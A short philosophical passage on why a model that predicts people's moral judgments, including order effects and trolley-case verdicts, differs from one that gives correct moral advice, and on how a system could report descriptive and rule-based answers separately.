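A perfect descriptive model would reproduce people's mistakes, such as judging an act more harshly because of the order in which they read two stories. Reproducing these mistakes makes a psychological theory more accurate, but it is a fault in a system that gives advice. Kanwal and colleagues warn that AI systems trained to imitate human judgments may copy the limitations behind those judgments, and they would prefer systems whose moral reasoning expands with their capacity. Such a system would still need a welfare function, and people disagree about what it should contain.

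Some corrections don't depend on a moral theory. If someone wrongly believes a drug is poisonous and condemns a nurse for giving it, researchers can tell him the facts and ask again. If his judgments of two stories change with the order in which he reads them, they can show him both together and ask whether the order should matter. His revised answers are still descriptive data, because they record what he thinks with better information or after more reflection.

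But consistency does not determine which judgment to revise. Someone who accepts diverting the trolley but rejects pushing the man may decide that the two cases are alike. She can then accept both acts or reject both. Facts about the trolley do not settle which she should do, and two equally careful people may choose differently. To call one of them mistaken, a modeller needs a view about whether it is wrong to use a person as a means, which consequentialists and deontologists dispute.

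It follows that if people ever make moral mistakes, a single answer cannot always match both what people think and what is right. Better technology will not remove this limit, but the limit doesn't rule out a complete descriptive model. McDowell and Dancy are mainly concerned with correct judgment. Even if no principles capture it, a model might still be able to predict ordinary people's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

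A system could also keep the two answers separate. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, it could report that most people would condemn pushing someone off the bridge to stop the trolley, that a rule of saving the most lives requires it, and that a ban on using people as means forbids it. Researchers could check the first statement with a survey. The other two follow from the rules as stated, and a survey could not show which rule is correct.
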